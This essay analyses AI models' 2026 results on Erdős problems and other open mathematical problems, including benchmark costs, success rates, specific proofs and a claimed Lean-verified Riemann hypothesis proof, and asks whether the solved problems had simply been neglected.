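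The models work without internet access. When one submits a proof, a program called Comparator checks it in a separate sealed environment. Comparator accepts the proof only if the theorem is identical to the trusted version and the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. It also makes Lean recheck the whole proof. A model therefore can't get credit by changing a definition or proving a similar-looking theorem.

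This check makes a success very reliable, but a failure is harder to interpret. A model may find a correct argument but reach the spending limit while translating it into Lean. The Lean version of the unit distance proof is 1.2 million lines long, and a solution of that length would almost certainly have failed under this benchmark's limit of $300 per attempt. A model also gets no credit for showing that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, even though mathematicians would often regard that result as conclusive.

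### Two solutions, then five

Five models each attempted all 68 conjectures once. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of them, Problems 74 and 126. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

Astra also disproved Problem 1 in the same run, but the disproof cost $405, which was over budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI metered its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Attempts that reached the limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore counted only solutions that cost at most $300 at Astra's actual prices, which excluded the disproof.

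Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different setups, which brought the total to five. All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers with distinct totals | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
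| 74 | Colouring infinite graphs | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside graphs | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Graphs that avoid a pattern | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra attempted 56 of the other 63 conjectures between two and five times each, and all 172 attempts failed. If each attempt had had a 3% chance of success, about five would have succeeded, and the chance of none succeeding would have been about 0.5%. Astra could solve two of the problems on the list reliably and three sometimes, but it probably had very little chance on most of the rest at these budgets, so its score of 3% probably overstates its chances on a typical problem.

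The repeated attempts also strengthen the evidence that Astra is better than the other models. Its two successes against their none could easily be luck, but it solved Problem 74 in all six attempts, each for less than $300, so its chance of success on that problem was probably above 60%. If the four other models had been equally good at it, the chance of all four failing would have been less than 3%.

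### Problem 1

Erdős called this "perhaps my first serious problem". It dates from 1931, when he was 18, and was probably the oldest of his problems still open.

Erdős conjectured that if no two different groups of n whole numbers have the same total, the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n, however large n is. The powers of 2 meet this condition, and the largest of them is half of 2^n. With 1, 2, 4 and 8, for example, every total from 0 to 15 comes from exactly one group. The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 also have 16 different totals, and the largest is 7 instead of 8.

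The largest number must be at least about 2^n/n, because the 2^n groups all have different totals and no total can be more than n times the largest number. Erdős and Leo Moser raised this lower limit to a constant times 2^n/√n, using the fact that most of the totals lie fairly close to their average. Mathematicians also looked for sets with a smaller largest number, and the best construction, which Tom Bohman published in 1998, brought it down to about 0.22 × 2^n.

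Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that for any fraction, however small, there are sets whose largest number is below that fraction of 2^n. The proof uses linear algebra and, in its current form, gives no estimate of how many numbers such a set needs.

While trying to understand the proof, Bloom found it more natural to describe it with lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. If two groups of the numbers had the same total, subtracting one group from the other would give zero. This is the same as multiplying each number by 1, 0 or −1 and adding the results. All the lists of whole-number multipliers that give zero form a lattice, and the conjecture is about lattices where the only list made up entirely of 1s, 0s and −1s is the one that is all zeros.

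Neglect is a poor explanation here, because mathematicians had worked on both sides of the question. Each improved construction was a step towards a counterexample, but from 1931 to 1998 they reduced the fraction only from 0.5 to 0.22, and nobody improved on that for the next 28 years.

### Problem 74

This problem concerns graphs, the networks of points and links from earlier sections. A graph is bipartite if you can colour its points with two colours so that linked points always have different colours. This is possible exactly when the graph has no closed loop with an odd number of links.

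In 1982 Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi suspected that an infinite graph could need infinitely many colours even if every finite part of it was almost bipartite. They thought that for any function f(n) that grows without limit, however slowly, there is such a graph in which any n points, with the links between them, become bipartite after at most f(n) links are deleted. Vojtěch Rödl had found such graphs when f(n) is a fixed small percentage of n, which allows far more deletions than a slowly growing f.

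Astra proved them wrong by showing that three colours are always sufficient if f grows slowly enough. The argument seems to work when f(n) is about log n / log log n, which is roughly five deletions for a million points, ignoring constants.

The proof deletes links in stages, removing the short odd loops first and then longer ones, until no odd loops are left and two colours are enough. It then puts the links back in reverse order. Where a restored link joins two points of the same colour, the proof uses the third colour to fix the clash, while controlling where that colour appears.

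Epoch AI calls the result a counterexample, but the counterexample is a rate of growth. To show that this rate worked, the model had to prove a theorem about all graphs, which it could not have done by searching through examples. The argument is elementary, so somebody could probably have found it in the 1980s.

### Were any of the five neglected?

Problem 126 is the most likely case. It concerns how few different primes you can get by adding every pair among n different whole numbers and collecting all the primes that divide the sums. Erdős and Paul Turán proved in 1934, in their first joint paper, that the number of primes is at least a constant times log n. Erdős later asked several times for a lower bound that grew faster than log n. Astra proved a lower bound of a constant times √n. For a million numbers, ignoring the constants, this raises the guaranteed number of primes from about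 14 to 1,000.

Astra solved Problem 126 in all four attempts and found three proofs that seem to be distinct, all elementary and fairly short. Having several short proofs makes it more plausible that few people had looked for one. But Problem 1196 also had several natural approaches, and a leading specialist had got stuck on it.

Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, was not neglected. A tree is a connected graph without loops. The conjecture says that if the points of a graph have more than k − 2 links each on average, the graph contains every tree with k points. Proving this with twice as many links is easy, and mathematicians had proved the full claim in many special cases. Fan Chung called it "one of the most tantalizing problems in extremal graph theory" in her collection of Erdős's graph problems.

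Astra's proof is nevertheless "surprisingly short and elegant", according to Adamczewski and Bloom. It takes every possible ordering of the graph's points and counts the links of the first point in each. The average of these counts is the average number of links per point. An inductive argument then shows that if some tree with k points is missing from the graph, this average is at most k − 2. Short proofs of famous conjectures are rare, and a reader who knew only the length of this one might well guess that nobody had tried to solve the problem.

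Problem 571 concerns the largest number of links that a graph with n points can have without containing a given bipartite pattern. For some patterns this number grows like n^α, and Erdős and Miklós Simonovits asked whether every fraction α from 1 up to, but not including, 2 occurs for some pattern. Mathematicians had shown this for many families of fractions, and Astra proved it for every fraction in the range. Bloom considers this the most difficult of the five proofs and expects people to need some time to understand it properly, including how it relates to the substantial earlier work.

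### Seventeen solutions by the end of October

By 29 October 2026, solvers had settled 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's results page for Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark. Epoch AI settled five of these with Astra, and many of the other solutions came from OpenAI's release of several hundred manuscripts on 6 October. The page gave the same count on 23 November, but Epoch AI updates it by hand, so the true number may have been higher by then.

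One of the October results was a proof of the conjecture in Problem 3, for which Erdős had offered $5,000. He conjectured that if the reciprocals of a set of positive whole numbers add up to infinity, the set contains evenly spaced sequences of any length. Ben Green and Terence Tao had proved the special case of the primes in 2004. *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's guide to the release, lists the new proof among those with a version in Lean.

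Another October result, which also has a Lean version, showed that five colours are not enough for the plane. This disproves one of Bloom's 68 conjectures, that the answer to the Hadwiger–Nelson problem is exactly 5. The problem remains open because the answer could still be 6 or 7.

In August, Bloom estimated that AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. AI solved seventeen more within about two months, which makes Astra's failures look less informative. Astra had tried Problem 3 at least once without success, and a different model proved it within weeks.

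Solvers may even have settled the hard problems faster than the ordinary ones. The 68 conjectures cover about a tenth of the problems open in August. If solvers had done equally well on the rest, they would have settled roughly 150 more. But the number of resolved problems on the whole site rose only from 565 in August to 576 on 17 October, by Epoch AI's and Willems's counts. The site was probably slow to record the October results, so this comparison could change.

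### Similar success rates with different meanings

Astra solved two of 68 problems, a success rate of 2.9%. Google DeepMind's formal search in May resolved nine of 353 Erdős statements, or 2.5%. With so few successes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 10% for Astra and from about 1% to 5% for DeepMind's search.

Nobody had selected the 353 statements for difficulty, so it would not be surprising if all nine successes were neglected questions. Bloom had tried to leave such questions out of his 68. For example, the DeepMind system settled only a variant of Problem 138 in May, and Bloom then put a version that was still open on his list.

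The two runs also used different systems, so comparing them can't show how much the choice of problems matters. That requires testing the same model on two lists. In Adamczewski's earlier tests, GPT-5.5 resolved 26% of the OEIS conjectures it tried and Claude Fable 5 resolved 44%. Neither model resolved any of Bloom's 68 problems, even with a larger budget per problem. A model that scores zero out of 68 probably has a true success rate below about 4%.

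Part of this gap exists because the OEIS conjectures are easier to state in Lean and better suited to automated proof. But that alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 44% to zero. The results for these two models fit the neglect explanation quite well, since they solved many questions that few people had tried and none that specialists had selected as hard.

It works less well for Astra, whose rate on the selected list was about the same as the May system's on an unselected one. Running Astra on the 353 statements under the same rules would show how much of this result came from improvement in the model.

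### The unit distance problem

The first clear case of AI solving a much-studied problem came in May 2026, when OpenAI announced a disproof of the unit distance conjecture, a problem with decades of partial results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the company found the disproof while evaluating an unreleased model.

Mathematicians generally believed the conjecture, but the model refuted it with a construction that uses algebraic number theory, the study of number systems that extend the ordinary whole numbers and fractions. Nine mathematicians commented on the result in a companion paper and gave a streamlined human version of the proof. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto, who won a Fields Medal that July and then left for OpenAI, called it "definitely an intimidating" construction.

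Quanta Magazine reports that people improved substantially on the model's result within weeks. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, then used related techniques to find a counterexample to the real-number version of the sum-product conjecture. The conjecture says, roughly, that a set of numbers can't have both few different sums and few different products. The version for whole numbers was still open in August, and it became one of Bloom's 68.

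OpenAI's model solved a problem that people had worked on seriously for a long time, with an idea that others could use immediately. We don't know how many comparable problems it failed to solve in the same evaluation.

### OpenAI's October release

The release of 6 October comes closer to providing the figures needed for a success rate, because OpenAI said it had attempted roughly 4,000 problems and reported 372 groups of results (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026).

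Leech and colleagues give OpenAI's own breakdown, in which 63% of the 372 results were full solutions and 27% settled special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or just under 6% of the problems tried. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised more than a dozen others. About 42% of the results had a Lean proof at that point.

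How OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems is unclear. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* mentions statistics on the number of attempted problems and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of them. But Henry Wilton, one of the mathematicians quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), complained that the company had not shared how it selected the problems or how often it failed on them. Comparing success rates across fields, or between old problems and new ones, would require a list of the failures. For example, the release has 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science and 31 in number theory, but these numbers don't show which field was easier for the model.

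By a rough calculation, the model apparently did more than twice as well on the prominent problems as on the rest. Leech and colleagues count proofs in the release for 90 of ProofAtlas's top 500 problems, so the model solved at least 18% of the ones OpenAI tried. The other 282 results came from between 3,500 and 3,910 problems, depending on how many of the top 500 OpenAI tried, which is a rate of 7% or 8%.

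This may overstate the difference, because OpenAI chose which results to release. If it left out about 350 successes on minor problems, the two rates would be equal. It may also have spent more effort on famous problems, as it apparently did on the zeta function. And the problems are ranked by importance rather than difficulty. But if AI mainly succeeded on problems that nobody had looked at, we would expect a lower success rate on more prominent problems, and there is no sign of that here.

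Specialists' reactions support the same conclusion. Xiaolei Wu, who works in group theory, wrote that the solved problems in that section were almost all the major open ones in his field. He had tried one of them many times with ChatGPT, without success. Wilton, who thinks the release could badly damage mathematics, named three of the problems and said there were at least ten others he cared about a lot. Both wrote within days, before anyone could have checked most of the proofs, but they didn't need to read them to know whether people in their field had been working on the problems.

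### The Riemann hypothesis

Few open problems, if any, had a longer record of attempts by leading mathematicians than the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The model's partial result in October, which took 199 pages, implies that the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). The hypothesis itself would lower the exponent to 1/2.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that the Lean community certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for the related Dirichlet L-functions. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann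 Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) confirmed both results by computer, along with a 76,000-line version of the proof that appeared five days after the first.

Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, so the model did not solve this problem alone from a single prompt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". However the two divided the work, neglect does not explain why the problem had stayed open. Many experts had tried it and failed, so a few weeks of a specialist's free time would not have been enough to solve it.

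### Neglected methods

A weaker form of neglect might still explain some of these results. Hundreds of people may have worked on a problem with the methods of its own field, while nobody tried a method from a distant one. In that case, people neglected the method, and someone who happened to know both fields might have solved the problem without extraordinary ability.

There are good reasons to expect such cases. Learning a distant field can take years and is unlikely to help with any particular problem, so few people will try. Dividing mathematics into 60 areas gives 1,770 pairs, and for many pairs only a handful of people can know both areas well. A model trained on papers from all 60 can try a distant method with almost no extra computation.

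Roman Sauer's account, also in Proofs and Prompts, is perhaps the clearest example. He has a favourite trick that replaces a manifold (a curved space of any dimension) with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave in the long run. He and Sabine Braun had used it in a paper on a question about curvature, and Hannah Alpert had extended their work in a later paper. OpenAI's model used the trick and both papers to solve two problems that, Sauer says, "could not be farther apart". The method was already in print, and Sauer, who invented it, knew how useful it could be in unexpected places, but apparently nobody had applied it to those two problems. He also calls the solutions "deeply creative", which suggests that knowing the trick would not have been enough.

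The October result on the zeta function also partly fits. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. They quote a judgment that its originality is "nothing much". However, the paper also proves a new sieve (a tool for counting primes and similar numbers), and number theorists had presumably known both methods for some time.

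The unit distance result is a weaker example than it first appears. It brought algebraic number theory into geometry, but Erdős's own construction from 1946 already depended on number theory. He took a square grid and chose a distance that occurs between very many pairs of its points. The best choice depends on which numbers are the sum of two squares in many ways, a standard topic in algebraic number theory. Quanta Magazine also wrote only that no one had "successfully applied" these ideas to the problem before, so somebody may have tried and failed.

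Astra's solutions fit this explanation less well. Its proofs for Problems 74 and 126 are elementary, and its proof for Problem 548 is a counting argument of a kind graph theorists use all the time. People in the field had the methods but had not found the right way to use them. Counting that as a neglected method too would make the explanation cover every possible solution, because any new proof contains at least one step that nobody had applied to the problem before.

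The weaker version is worth testing only if it also claims that the method existed before the solution, that nobody with the right training had seriously tried it on the problem, and that an expert who knew which method to use could have finished with modest effort. Evidence against any of these claims would count against it, such as an unpublished notebook showing that someone had tried the same method and got stuck, or a solution that needed a substantial new technique. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians could do many new things with the "clever new ideas" in the 372 October results once they understood them. If he is right, many of those results contain more than an old method applied to a new problem.

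Even where the weaker version is true, it gives much less reason to discount what AI did. A specialist with a free month could have solved a neglected problem. Applying a neglected method required knowing two fields, seeing the connection and carrying it through, which people who had worked on the problem for decades had not done. If the weaker version is true, progress may slow once models have tried the useful combinations of known methods. A steady supply of solutions that introduce new techniques would be evidence against that.

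The third condition, that finding the method is the hard part, would be fairly cheap to test on Bloom's list. The models that Epoch AI had evaluated by the end of October had published training cutoffs no later than June 2026, before anyone had solved any of the 17. Researchers could give GPT-5.5 or Claude Fable 5 each solved problem again with the same $300 budget and one added sentence naming the method that worked. In other attempts, the sentence would name an irrelevant method, in case any hint at all improved a model's results. If the right hint turned most of the failures into solutions, finding the method was the main obstacle. If the models still failed, the difficulty lay more in carrying out the method or in writing the result in Lean. Researchers could separate those two by asking for solutions in ordinary mathematical prose and having experts grade them.
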